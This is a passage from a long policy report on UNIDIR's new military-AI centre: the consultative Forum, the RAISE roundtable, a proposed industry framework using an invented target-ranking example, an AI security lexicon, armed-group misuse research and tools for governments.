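UN80, the reform plan Guterres launched in 2025 to make the UN cheaper and more efficient, could have larger effects. UNIDIR (2026) has publicly welcomed it. In his July report, Geiss offers closer "strategic alignment" with UNODA but insists on the autonomy in UNIDIR's statute. His wording suggests he sees a need to defend that autonomy, though he does not mention a merger. Closer alignment might reduce duplication, but it could also make UNIDIR more cautious, especially if its research plans had to fit those of an office that serves all member states.

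UNIDIR has already frozen new positions, shortened contracts for vacant ones and limited travel to essential trips. It is keeping the Deputy Director post empty to save money. It is also reviewing where its staff should be based, which is awkward for the Centre because Geiss promoted it in June partly on its location. The Geneva foundation's grant may help keep staff in the city, since that is close to the foundation's purpose.

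A shortage of funds is more likely to leave the Centre with fewer researchers and slower projects than to close it soon. UNIDIR started as an interim arrangement and has lasted 46 years, mostly on voluntary money, and it worked on military AI before it had a Centre. A multi-year pledge to the Centre, or regular-budget money for the person who runs it, would better justify calling it "permanent".

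## Who can join the Forum, and what can it decide?

Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups can ask to join the Forum. UNIDIR calls the Forum "consultative", which almost certainly means that members can give advice but cannot make decisions that bind states or companies. UNIDIR does not appear to have published membership criteria, a meeting schedule or rules of procedure yet.

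### How to join

UNIDIR says on the Centre's page that the Forum is open to "stakeholders committed to engaging", a condition almost anyone could meet. It has not publicly explained whether applicants need relevant expertise, whether staff check a company's record, or who can reject an applicant.

The procedure for joining was informal in June. UNIDIR asked people at the breakfast briefing for "expressions of interest" and gave one of its researchers, Yasmin Afina, as the contact. An organisation that wants to join now presumably writes to UNIDIR or fills in a form. In mid-November the menu on UNIDIR's website listed the Centre's conference, its older roundtable, the industry framework and a policy database, but not the Forum. The website may just not have been updated yet, but outsiders have no obvious place to look for a list of members or a record of meetings.

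It is also unclear whether people join as individuals or on behalf of their employers. A defence ministry that joined as an institution would probably tell its representative what to say. An official who joined in a personal capacity could speak more freely but could not commit the ministry to anything. Three speakers at UNIDIR's June conference, including a British civil servant and an African Union official, took part strictly in a personal capacity.

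Nothing suggests that members have to pay, but UNIDIR's June notice invited participation in the Forum and financial or other "support" in the same sentence, so some donors may well become members. Any companies among them could then be advising on guidelines for their own industry. A published rule on conflicts of interest would help.

### What members can decide

Members will probably comment on drafts, supply information and point out problems, while UNIDIR's staff write the documents and decide what to change. Members might also want to issue a joint statement, but UNIDIR has not said whether they could, or whether they would need a vote or a consensus to do so. Even a unanimous statement would have no legal force, because UNIDIR has no power over states and so cannot give the Forum any.

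The members may have some say in how the Centre is run. One item on the June agenda was an overview of the Centre's "governance structure" and of how states and others could engage with the Centre through the Forum. That could mean members will help set the Centre's priorities, or only that they will meet its staff there. UNIDIR has not explained how the Forum relates to the Centre's advisory council either. Members' views on priorities would only be advice to UNIDIR and its Board of Trustees.

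There is a reasonable argument for such a weak body. In Beijing, Geiss said a major convention on military AI was unlikely in the short term and urged governments and industry to turn to pragmatic dialogue, according to Yang. UNIDIR's trustees, in their other role as the Secretary-General's disarmament advisers, took a similar view of security talks in general. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), they called informal dialogues that include outside experts "important complements to formal processes". They added that when trust is low, progress may depend on small practical measures that can work without a wider political agreement.

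The trustees oversee an institute that organises such dialogues, so they are not neutral about how valuable the dialogues are. Still, a government that refuses to negotiate may be willing to send someone to a non-binding meeting. But a company can also attend, hear its targeting software criticised and make no changes.

### RAISE, the earlier roundtable

The best guide to how the Forum might work is RAISE, the roundtable that UNIDIR and Microsoft launched in Bellagio in March 2024. Its six themes are:

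- building the knowledge base;
- the human element;
- trust-building;
- data practices;
- life-cycle management, or looking after a system from its design to its retirement;
- addressing destabilisation.

These are broad enough for people from rival states to accept without settling any dispute between them. UNIDIR used them in a policy brief and, with Microsoft, in a session at the 2024 REAIM summit.

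UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members, including two UNIDIR staff. Two members are from China, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Tsinghua University, and one is from Russia, Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy. The members from American institutions include an engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Other members work for the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore, the Dutch foreign ministry, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN human rights office.

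Most of the listed members are researchers. Only the Dutch, Kenyan and Singaporean members are listed under a government ministry. Microsoft has two members, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and two smaller firms, Cassi AI and Advai, have one each. The list includes none of the largest arms manufacturers, nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and no group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. Some members have chosen to stay off the public list, so the full membership may be more balanced.

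UNIDIR says taking part in RAISE does not imply any specific position on security and defence. This rule probably made the mix of countries possible, since a Chinese academic and a British defence contractor can both join without endorsing each other's views. It also means the six themes do not show that governments agree. If UNIDIR applies the same rule to the Forum, a long list of members will show interest in the subject, but not support for whatever UNIDIR publishes afterwards.

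### The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics

RAISE also led to a much larger event, which UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* describes as annual. UNIDIR held the first one in Geneva on 27–28 March 2025. About 500 people attended in person and another 6,000 followed online. UNIDIR reported that it was its best-attended event up to then.

Most of the programme comes from an open call for proposals, according to UNIDIR's overview of the conference. The 2025 call drew more than 245 abstracts from authors of 53 nationalities. A researcher with a good idea could therefore present it without belonging to any organisation.

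The first conference took place shortly before a deadline for sending views on military AI to the UN Secretary-General, who had to report to the General Assembly. UNIDIR (2026) calls the conference a channel for input into such processes. This is probably the most realistic way for a consultative meeting to affect diplomacy. A participant can put an argument they heard there into a submission, UN staff can include it in a report, and governments can read the report before they negotiate. It is hard to tell whether the conference changed any submissions in 2025.

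The second conference followed on 18–19 June 2026. UNIDIR's agenda shows how wide a range of people it can attract:

- Palantir, which supplies Maven, gave a demonstration on AI governance.
- Helsing, a German company that makes military AI, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, joined Microsoft and the UN human rights office on a panel about industry's responsibilities.
- Diplomats from Russia, Brazil and Egypt discussed how to govern military AI.
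- The French and South Korean ambassadors and China's disarmament ambassador discussed the role of stakeholders. Oddly, no company or civil society group was on that panel.

The agenda lists no American diplomat, but it is good evidence that UNIDIR can bring Chinese and Russian officials and major defence companies to the same event, and the Forum will need them.

The agenda is weaker evidence that these people would work together. It included 16 five-minute talks, and most participants would have spent most of the two days listening. The closest thing to a joint product was a crowdsourcing exercise run by Phaedra Boinodiris of IBM, who was due to present a "live requirements blueprint" on the second afternoon.

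UNIDIR also says that the 2026 conference "reached over 320,000 people". That figure probably includes people who only saw a post, since UNIDIR's annual report uses "reached" for its social media campaigns, so it does not mean that attendance grew fiftyfold in a year.

### What the Forum could add

The conference lasts two days a year, and RAISE is fairly small. A forum as open as the conference that kept meeting, as RAISE does, would be useful, especially if its members had drafts to work on.

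The AI security lexicon is a good example. An engineer might call a drone "autonomous" because it can fly home after losing its radio signal, while a diplomat might take the word to mean a weapon that chooses its own targets. They might discover the misunderstanding at a conference. A group that met several times could also rewrite the definition, try it out on colleagues and come back with the problems. This would take regular meetings and fairly stable attendance, so a forum that met once a year would add little to the conference.

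The Forum's usefulness also depends on who joins. Seven of the 24 RAISE members from outside UNIDIR also spoke at the 2026 conference. Some overlap is natural because few people know both AI and arms control well, and seeing the same people helps participants build trust. But UNIDIR also has an Expert Network on the governance of military AI, and it has not said whether RAISE will continue separately or become part of the Forum. If the same people fill all these groups, the Forum will mostly be another meeting for them. Serving officers, leading AI companies and critics of military AI would bring more new information and perspectives.

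### Is it the first forum of its kind?

Lederer's Associated Press story, which ABC News ran, calls the Forum "the first international forum for key players". According to Global Issues, Geiss made the narrower claim that it was "the first and only such forum within the UN system so far". The main earlier candidates for "first" compare as follows.

| | Part of the UN system? | Who takes part | Continues between meetings? |
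|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits, since 2023 | No | Governments, companies, researchers | Partly, through regional consultations |
| RAISE, since March 2024 | Yes, through UNIDIR | Researchers, companies, some officials | Yes |
| Global Conference, since March 2025 | Yes, through UNIDIR | Anyone who registers | No |
| Informal exchanges, June 2026 | Yes | Mainly governments | No |
| The Forum, announced for October 2026 | Yes, through UNIDIR | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Apparently intended |

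Lederer's version is wrong, because the REAIM summits had already been bringing governments and companies together for more than three years. UNIDIR (2026) reports that it and the UN human rights office held a closed-door roundtable with industry representatives at the February 2026 summit. A separate commission linked to the summits had already spent 18 months on a report about military AI, according to HCSS (2025), the Dutch think tank that served as its secretariat. Lederer was paraphrasing, so the mistake may not have come from Geiss.

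His version leaves out REAIM, which is outside the UN. The informal exchanges don't contradict it either. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), says those meetings could develop into a consolidated forum, but one for dialogue between governments.

UNIDIR's own earlier projects are stronger evidence against Geiss's claim. UNIDIR headlined its article on the 2025 conference *A landmark forum for AI governance in security and defence*, and in a UNIDIR notice before the event, Geiss had called it a "critical platform for policymakers, experts, and industry leaders". The conference lasted only two days and was not a standing body, but UNIDIR's RAISE has had members from several sectors since 2024.

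The claim can therefore be true only if "such" refers to something that RAISE lacks. The most likely differences are open membership, a formal place for governments and a broader subject. RAISE concentrates on security and defence, while the Forum is also supposed to cover international peace and security more generally. The Forum may be the first standing group on military AI in the UN system that any government or organisation can join, but outsiders cannot check this until UNIDIR publishes the terms of membership.

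In June, Persi Paoli made a more cautious case for the Centre as a whole. He told UNIDIR's interviewer that there was "no shortage" of AI initiatives, but that relatively few focused on international peace and security.

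## What would the industry framework ask of companies that build military AI?

UNIDIR does not appear to have published a draft or outline of the industry framework. It has described the framework's purpose, the kinds of company decisions it will cover and the existing rules it will build on. Those descriptions allow a reasonable guess at what the framework will ask of companies, but not at how demanding it will be.

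### From A Coruña to the October consultations

UNIDIR and the UN human rights office presented the framework at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, as they began writing it. On its project page, *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, UNIDIR calls the framework "proposed" and describes its contents in the future tense, although it reported a week after the summit that the two organisations had "launched" the framework and that it "sets out" guidelines for companies.

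They held their closed-door roundtable with companies just before the launch, under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. According to UNIDIR, the companies discussed how they see the risks, how people might misuse their products, where testing and other checks fall short, and whether a framework would be valuable at this point.

UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as collaborators. Others have chosen not to be listed publicly. Palantir, which supplies Maven, is not named but could be among the unlisted collaborators. UNIDIR says that contributing implies no endorsement and no binding commitment, so Microsoft's participation does not commit it to following the guidelines it is helping to write.

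The framework was still in development in October. According to the Associated Press, Geiss told reporters in New York that UNIDIR would consult defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors that week, alongside governments, academics and civil society. That group is much wider than the three named collaborators. Subcontractors matter because they may do work that the main supplier never checks closely, such as labelling the images used to train a system, and investors matter because they can set conditions before a company has any customers.

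UNIDIR does not seem to have published the results of those consultations or a date for a first draft. The project's page had the same description in August as in February.

### What UNIDIR has said about the contents

The guidelines are for "industry actors" in military AI, a term UNIDIR does not define. It could cover many kinds of company. *Collaboration without over-reliance*, by Bruun and Goussac (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists long-established arms manufacturers, defence startups, big technology companies and developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products.

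The same guideline could mean very different things to the developer of a general model and to a customer that builds the model into targeting software. The developer may not know about that use, and the customer may not know what data the developer used to train the model. UNIDIR will have to explain which checks each company should make.

UNIDIR hopes the framework will also show governments what responsible buying of military AI looks like. In an article on 28 October, it called a shared framework "vital for States".

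Accounts differ on which stages the framework will cover. On the project's page, UNIDIR mentions design, data, testing, and maintenance and support after deployment. The Global Issues report on Geiss's October briefing refers only to the design and development stage. The wider version is probably right, because it comes from UNIDIR itself and the reporter may have left some stages out.

In SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo expect many AI products to need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers while armies are using them. Guidelines that covered only development would leave out that work.

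UNIDIR says the framework will rest on international law, and two sets of rules are especially relevant. One is international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. Armed forces must attack only military targets, must not launch attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must take precautions to spare civilians. These duties fall mainly on states and others who fight, so a software company cannot work out what it should do day to day from them alone.

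The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights help fill this gap. They are not a treaty, but many UN bodies have endorsed them. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, explain that under the principles, companies have their own responsibility to identify, prevent, mitigate and account for harm to human rights. This responsibility covers both their own operations and their business relationships. The principles also call on companies to respect humanitarian law, and apply equally to suppliers of military AI.

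This process is usually called human rights due diligence. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project already produces guidance on applying the principles to technology, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OHCHR B-Tech Project releases guidance on implementing the UN Guiding Principles* describes. B-Tech is also working on a guide to due diligence for individual products, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026). That would suit military AI well, because a company may sell both office software and targeting tools, and a review of the whole company could easily miss the dangers of the targeting tools.

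The human rights office has also told governments what it considers thorough due diligence, in a report to the UN Human Rights Council. *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, from the digital policy project CADE, summarises the advice. Checks should be continuous and cover design, training data, deployment, monitoring and remedies for people who have been harmed. If nobody can reduce a serious risk enough, states should avoid or ban the system, including in military applications. The report concerns the duties of states, so UNIDIR cannot simply copy it into guidelines for companies. But the office is the framework's co-author, and its report is probably the best available guide to what it will want.

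The Global Commission linked to the REAIM summits has also written guidance for companies, organised by the stages of a system's life. UNODA's *Responsible by Design* lists Persi Paoli among the commission's experts, so UNIDIR's staff presumably know that work well. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the A Coruña summit's outcome text, takes note of the commission's emphasis on "responsibility by design" and on accountability throughout a system's life.

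### An example: software that ranks possible targets

Suppose a company builds software that scores every building in a war zone from 0 to 100 for how likely enemy forces are to be using it. Officers see only the buildings above a minimum score. Enemy forces are using 40 of the 2,000 buildings in a district. Two settings for the minimum score might work as follows, using invented but plausible numbers.

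| Minimum score | Buildings listed | Military | Civilian | Military buildings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 16 |
| 70 | 80 | 36 | 44 | 4 |

The lower setting finds 12 more military buildings but also shows the officers 38 more civilian ones. Bruun and Goussac list such thresholds among the company decisions that affect whether an army can comply with humanitarian law. At the design stage, the framework would probably ask the company to record why it chose its default setting and to explain the setting's consequences to the customer.

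How the software orders the list is another design decision. Suppose it multiplies the probability that a target is military by a rating of the target's importance. A suspected headquarters with a probability of 50% and an importance of 10 gets 5 points. A supply depot with a probability of 95% and an importance of 4 gets 3.8. The headquarters comes first, although it is just as likely to be a civilian building.

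An officer in a hurry could easily assume that the first target on the list is the most certain one. The company could prevent that mistake by showing the two numbers separately. Useful guidelines would cover details like this, because neither display is unlawful in itself and the army may never know that the company had a choice.

UNIDIR would presumably want companies to test their systems in conditions close to those of real use, including outdated intelligence, deliberate deception and tired operators. David Sully, the head of the AI company Advai, has said that current systems "fail constantly" and are easily misled, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, which is a good reason to insist on realistic testing.

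It is unclear whether the framework will set a pass mark. Governments would struggle to agree on an acceptable share of civilian buildings in a list of targets, and a published number might look like permission to reach it. The framework is more likely to require companies to measure and disclose the share. UNIDIR has also not said whether a company may do all its own testing or should use an independent laboratory.

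When the company sells the software, the Guiding Principles cover its relationship with the customer. The company would have to look at how the army has treated civilians, whether the army will train its operators, and whether it plans to use the software in the conditions the company tested it for. A government's approval of the sale would not be enough, because the principles give the company a responsibility of its own. Bruun and Goussac suggest that contracts could require suppliers to disclose information relevant to humanitarian law, such as the figures in the table.

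The hardest and most important decision at this stage is when to refuse. UNIDIR's public description does not list customers or uses that a company should turn down. At least until a draft appears, a company that found serious problems with a buyer would get no help from the description in deciding whether to refuse.

After deployment, the company might change the software every few weeks. The framework would probably ask for new tests after important changes and for a way to report failures. Bruun and Bo point out that armies without enough technical knowledge may also depend on the supplier's advice during operations. The supplier's employees could then be very close to the fighting, and in some circumstances a company's staff or property can become lawful targets. Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates earlier this year. UNIDIR has not said whether the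 guidelines will warn companies about the risk of being targeted.

If the software's ranking contributes to a strike on a school, the company might never learn that it did, because the army holds the records and may classify them. Due diligence is supposed to include remedies, but it is hard to see what remedy a supplier could offer to people it cannot identify. The company could at least suspend support until the army had investigated. UNIDIR has not said whether it will recommend that, and an army at war would be very reluctant to buy software on those terms.

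### The case for starting with companies

Geiss mainly argues that company decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and predictable and whether armies can use it lawfully. The ranking example largely supports him. The company chooses the data, the scoring method and the display before an officer sees the list, and even a careful officer cannot recover a warning that the designers left out.

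Guidelines for companies can also benefit armies whose governments would never sign a treaty on military AI, because a clearer display helps every army that buys the software. UNIDIR can publish the guidelines without the agreement of every state and revise them as the technology changes.

Many companies would probably benefit from the help. Bruun and Goussac found that references to humanitarian law were largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Palantir, Anduril, Helsing, Anthropic, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. This is only indirect evidence, because a company can employ good lawyers without advertising them, but it gives reason to doubt that all suppliers already know what the law requires of their customers.

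However, customers can change many of these settings, which limits Geiss's argument. The company in the example may deliver its software with a minimum score of 90, but the army can lower it to 70 on the first day of a war. If Kahn and her co-authors are right, Israeli commanders made a similar choice with Lavender.

Whether an attack is lawful depends on the system, how soldiers use it and the circumstances, so Bruun and Goussac warn governments against treating compliance as an engineering problem that suppliers can solve. They want states to be able to check suppliers' claims themselves, through legal reviews and independent testing. Good company guidelines would make those checks easier, but a ministry that relied on the guidelines instead could end up worse off.

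### Who would enforce the guidelines?

At present, nobody would enforce the framework. UNIDIR cannot inspect or fine companies, and it has announced no certification or public reporting system. The framework would be a form of soft law, which UNIDIR researchers Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) describe as measures that shape behaviour "without strict legal mandates or enforcement".

Goodwill is hard to rely on in the arms industry. Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law* (2026), a working paper based on a seminar, describes a convergence of corporate and state interests in which accountability is "neither demanded nor delivered". The government that could punish a supplier is often also its best customer, and may be reluctant to look closely at what went wrong. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Arnaud Valli of the defence AI company Comand AI has said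 that principles for defence AI often clash with profit motives. For example, a company that spends an extra six months on testing could lose the contract to a faster competitor.

Binding law does not currently solve the problem either. The European Union's AI Act imposes direct obligations on providers of some AI systems but exempts systems exclusively for military purposes.

Purchasing contracts are the most promising way to enforce the guidelines. If a defence ministry put the example's disclosure rule in a contract, a supplier that hid the figures would breach the contract and could lose money. CADE reports that the UN human rights office already regards public procurement as a major gap in human rights protection, because governments often buy AI under rules with weak standards. UNIDIR evidently has something similar in mind when it offers governments clarity about procurement.

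Investors could also apply the guidelines before they fund a company. *When algorithms go to war*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that investors and financial institutions share the responsibility for due diligence, although states bear the main responsibility for making and enforcing rules. Both routes depend on ministries or investors choosing to use the guidelines, and none has publicly promised to do so.

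Critics also worry that voluntary rules distract from existing law. Joris and her co-authors write that with so many initiatives on "responsible" and "ethical" use, people may lose sight of existing legal obligations. In June, Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reminded diplomats that human rights law is binding in war as well as peace, and that it covers the development of AI as well as its use. UNIDIR could reduce this risk by marking which of its guidelines restate the law and which are only good practice.

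### Can companies help to write their own rules?

UNIDIR needs companies because they know how the systems work, and guidelines written without them might include tests that nobody can carry out. In June, companies played only a marginal part in the official informal exchanges, and Joris and her co-authors report that most of the sector's big technology companies did not actively participate.

The danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over the rules that govern it. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun examine this danger in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). Governments have insisted that they alone should make decisions on governance, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control is not enough, because officials who lack technical knowledge may end up relying on the companies' view of what is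 possible.

Microsoft is both a contributor to the framework and a donor to UNIDIR. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) lists nine funders of the Security and Technology Programme, and Microsoft is the only company among them. Its 2025 donation was about 2% of UNIDIR's voluntary income. Even if all of it went to the programme, it probably covered only about 6% of the programme's costs. UNIDIR could survive without this money, so Microsoft probably cannot dictate the framework's text. But it could still have influence without making threats, because staff may hesitate to criticise a company that has supported their work for years.

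The contributors' anonymity is a bigger problem. It may help companies speak frankly about their failures, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who asked for a weaker rule. UNIDIR could protect individual speakers and still publish the list of companies, the successive drafts and a summary of the changes that industry requested. It could also seek technical advice outside industry. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for directly involving AI experts from diverse fields, many of whom work at universities.

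Companies are also unlikely to propose rules against building profitable products. Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), objects to asking only how to make "instruments of violence" comply with the law, and would also ask whether present choices are leading to a more violent future. Guidelines for building a ranking tool well do not address whether a company should build one.

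Outsiders can judge the finished text fairly well by whether it advises companies on what to refuse. The UN human rights office has already told states to avoid or ban some systems. If the framework it is writing with UNIDIR contains no corresponding advice for companies, one plausible explanation would be industry influence, and another would be pressure from governments that want to buy the systems.

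### When the customer wants other terms

A company that follows the guidelines may still face a defence ministry that demands something different. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department is relevant here. Anthropic decided to restrict the department's use of its AI for military purposes, according to an opinion article in The Irish Times, *Should decisions about whether AI can be used in war be left* (2026).

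The decision shows that a supplier will sometimes set limits for a very powerful customer, but it is much weaker evidence that such limits work. Brennan writes that Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven during the Iran war, so the restrictions either allowed that use, came too late to affect it or failed to prevent it. Testing whether the limits worked would require comparing their exact terms with what the department did afterwards.

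The department's alternatives matter as much as Anthropic's intentions. If another company offers a similar model without the restrictions, Anthropic's refusal may change who gets the contract but have little effect on the war. The "common baseline" that UNIDIR wants to create could help, because customers can't avoid a limit by switching suppliers if all the good suppliers have adopted it. But most of the leading companies would need to follow the guidelines, and UNIDIR has so far asked contributors for no commitment.

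The Irish Times article raises a different objection, that individual companies should not make such decisions. Voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company, who might set limits that are too loose, or so strict that they block uses that would protect civilians. A company can also usually drop limits it set itself when its managers change or it needs the business.

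## What else is the Centre producing?

Besides the industry framework, Geiss told the Forum in October about the AI security lexicon and a project on misuse of AI by non-State armed groups. Neither appears to be finished. The Centre has produced more in practical guidance and research, although UNIDIR's staff began much of that work before June.

### The AI security lexicon

UNIDIR announced the lexicon in June and was still developing it in October. It does not appear to have published a draft, a list of terms or a completion date. According to Global Issues, Geiss said that confusion over key terms hinders trust and cooperation.

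Engineers use "autonomous" to mean that a system works without help, while diplomats use it to mean that a system chooses and attacks targets. This difference could change how states vote. Suppose a draft resolution asked states to keep all "autonomous systems" under constant human supervision. The two groups might apply it as follows.

| System | Engineer's sense | Diplomat's sense |
|---|---|---|
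| Cargo drone that plans its own route | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Ship's gun that, once switched on, fires at incoming missiles by itself | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve | Autonomous in ranking, but not in attacking | Not autonomous |

The resolution would require someone to watch every cargo drone if the term were read in the engineer's sense, and many defence ministries would object. In the diplomat's sense, it would cover the ship's gun but not the drones. Two governments that want the same rule could therefore vote in opposite ways. A lexicon entry giving both meanings would help the drafters notice the problem and write "weapons that select and attack targets" instead.

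The words "safety" and "security" are hard to translate. In English, engineers generally use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. If targeting software mistakes a bus for an army truck, that is a safety problem if its developers used poor training images, but a security problem if an enemy tampered with the images. The safety problem calls for better data and more testing, while the security problem calls for tighter control over access to the data.

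Chinese, Russian and Spanish, three of the UN's six official languages, usually use one word for both safety and security. A Spanish-speaking official who reads that a system has passed tests of its *seguridad* cannot tell which of the two was tested. French has two words, but specialists do not use them consistently. *Sûreté* means safety in the nuclear industry and security in aviation. A translator can add an explanation, but must first find out which meaning the author intended.

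English speakers also disagree about what terms mean. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarises a webinar that UNODA held in May for more than 160 diplomats, engineers and others. Some panellists complained that parts of the AI community had departed from the original engineering meanings of "safety" and "red teaming" (testing a system by attacking it). The panel also offered two definitions of "trust".

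The panel's discussion of accuracy shows how a misunderstanding could have consequences on the battlefield. To a developer, accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on a particular set of test cases. Predictability is much broader. It means being able to anticipate how a weapon will behave in all the circumstances in which an army expects to use it. A system could score 95% on images of desert roads and do badly in snow. An officer who assumed the score applied to both would trust the system too much and might spend less time checking its targets.

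Clear definitions would help in all these cases because the people involved are misunderstanding one another, but many disputes about words don't come from misunderstanding. According to Richard, one panellist noted that US policy is based on "appropriate human judgment", which allies and international institutions may not adopt. Many other governments prefer "meaningful human control". Experienced delegates know the difference and argue about it because the choice could affect which weapons their armies may use.

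The *Lexicon* from the RRU Centre for International Law, at an Indian university, records what states mean by key terms in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It notes that differing interpretations often reflect states' positions and strategic preferences. UNIDIR could do the same for a wider range of military AI. Attributing each meaning to the governments that use it would probably be more useful than giving a single definition that half of them reject.

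Governments may also want a term to stay vague. Richard notes that international talks can produce a text whose wording nearly everyone accepts, even though they disagree about what it requires. An exact definition could expose that disagreement, and the text could lose votes as a result.

UNIDIR has faced similar problems in outer space policy, where its practical tools include a Lexicon for Outer Space Security, first published in 2023. Translators have the same difficulty with "space safety" and "space security", and a reference book can largely solve it. "Space weapon" is much harder to define. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty that defined a weapon in outer space as an object located there. The United States objected that this left out missiles fired at satellites from the ground.

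A lexicon can save a new diplomat several days of reading by presenting a definition alongside the objection to it, but diplomats must still decide whether a treaty should cover ground-launched missiles. In September 2023, a UN working group on threats in space ended without agreeing on a report. A lexicon probably would not have prevented that, since the main disputes were political.

The AI lexicon will probably need revising more often than the one on space. Even "AI" has many definitions, as SIPRI notes, and the usual meaning of a term like "agent" can change within a year or two. The panellists at UNODA's webinar also wanted a set of terms that was both technically sound and endorsed. UNIDIR can do the technical work, but governments would need to endorse the terms.

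### Misuse of AI by armed groups

The project on armed groups is under way and is older than the Centre. UNIDIR announced it in August 2025 in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*. Researchers would first examine how such groups could obtain, adapt or build AI, then, in a second phase planned for 2026, study how governments and companies could respond. UNIDIR does not appear to have published findings from either phase.

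Geiss worries that as AI tools become easier to use, armed groups will be able to carry out more sophisticated operations. He wants the Forum to address the use of AI to plan, carry out and supply such operations. His concern is plausible, since a small group without trained staff may gain more from a capable AI assistant than an army that already has planners. But it is mostly a prediction, and there is little public evidence for it.

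A United Nations report on military AI describes such systems as increasingly attractive to both states and non-State actors, but this does not show that armed groups use them. *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*, by Koithara, covers a joint report by two UN bodies. The article calls the report new, but it dates from 2021, before the first popular chatbots. The forecast was reasonable then, but repeating it adds no new cases.

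The evidence on propaganda is better. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, reports that Iranian-backed groups spread fabricated footage and images after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Armed groups also use drones widely, and in January UNIDIR published a study of this in Myanmar. But people can fly drones by remote control without AI, so drone use is weak evidence of AI use.

The lack of evidence does not mean that misuse is rare, because armed groups hide their methods, intelligence agencies seldom publish what they find, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether a group used a chatbot to plan something. UNIDIR calls the risks "relatively underexplored". Even a cautious count of confirmed cases, kept separate from suspected ones, would be useful.

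The researchers chose two case studies, on commercial drones converted for combat and on malicious uses of language models, especially open-source ones. These call for different responses. A drone is a physical object, so a government can require licences for sensitive parts and customs officers can inspect shipments. But strict controls would also affect farmers and rescue services, who buy many of the same parts.

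Once a developer releases a language model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, and because the model is a file, customs officers have nothing physical to inspect. Governments and companies would have to test the model for dangerous uses before its release or investigate people who misuse it afterwards. UNIDIR plans to assess export controls, information exchanges between states and gaps in national law enforcement. It has also promised to look at jurisdiction, which matters when the developer, the user and the victim are in different countries.

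Developers could also do more. SIPRI (2025), in a joint project with UNODA, found that responsible practices among AI developers were progressing, but inconsistently, and called for governments to coordinate. Without coordination, one company's safeguards may achieve little, because an armed group can use another company's equally capable model.

### Tools for governments

The Centre's database of national policies is already online. UNIDIR called it the AI Policy Portal until this autumn and now calls it the AI, Peace and Security Portal. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence* lists transparency, sharing information and building confidence between states among the portal's purposes. An official drafting a rule on human control could use the portal to see how other governments have worded theirs, which would save time in a ministry with only one or two people on the subject.

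The portal's effect on confidence is more doubtful, because a rival can learn from a published policy what a government has promised but not what its army does. The portal also depends on what governments choose to publish, so it will probably contain the most information about the more open ones. It may be most useful for comparing a state's policy from one year to the next, since a quietly dropped promise could be an early sign of a change in practice.

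UNIDIR also published its final guidelines for national AI strategies on 19 October, the day before Geiss's press conference in New York. It had issued the *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* in 2024, well before the Centre existed. The final guidelines are the clearest example of a project that UNIDIR promised at the June launch and has since completed.

When UNIDIR started the work, most national AI policies left out security and defence or barely mentioned them, and only a handful of strategies had a section on the subject. Guterres had already urged governments to write strategies for responsible AI. UNIDIR set out to guide them through drafting, adopting, carrying out and reviewing a strategy.

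The review stage may matter most, because a strategy written for software that recommends actions could be out of date once a ministry buys software that carries them out. Panellists at UNODA's webinar raised the more basic question of whether AI is the right tool for a given task, and they wanted governments to keep the option of not using it. A ministry that starts by asking how to adopt AI could easily skip that question.

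Such guidance will probably help smaller states most. The United States and China have large staffs to write their own policies, and neither is likely to change course because of a UNIDIR document. Richard reports a suggestion that worked examples would especially help countries that cannot yet buy military AI but expect to. It is too early to know whether any ministry has used the final guidelines.

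Training is the least developed of these tools, at least for military AI. On the Centre's page, UNIDIR promises training, but of the seven courses, fellowships and briefing series under the UNIDIR Academy, only the Women in AI Fellowship has AI in its name. UNIDIR published news of the fellowship two days before the Centre opened and described its aim as making AI governance more representative and inclusive.

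The Centre can therefore build on the existing fellowship. UNIDIR does not appear to have announced a general course on military AI for officials or officers, but its course on international law and cyberspace would be an obvious model for one.

### Research since June 2026

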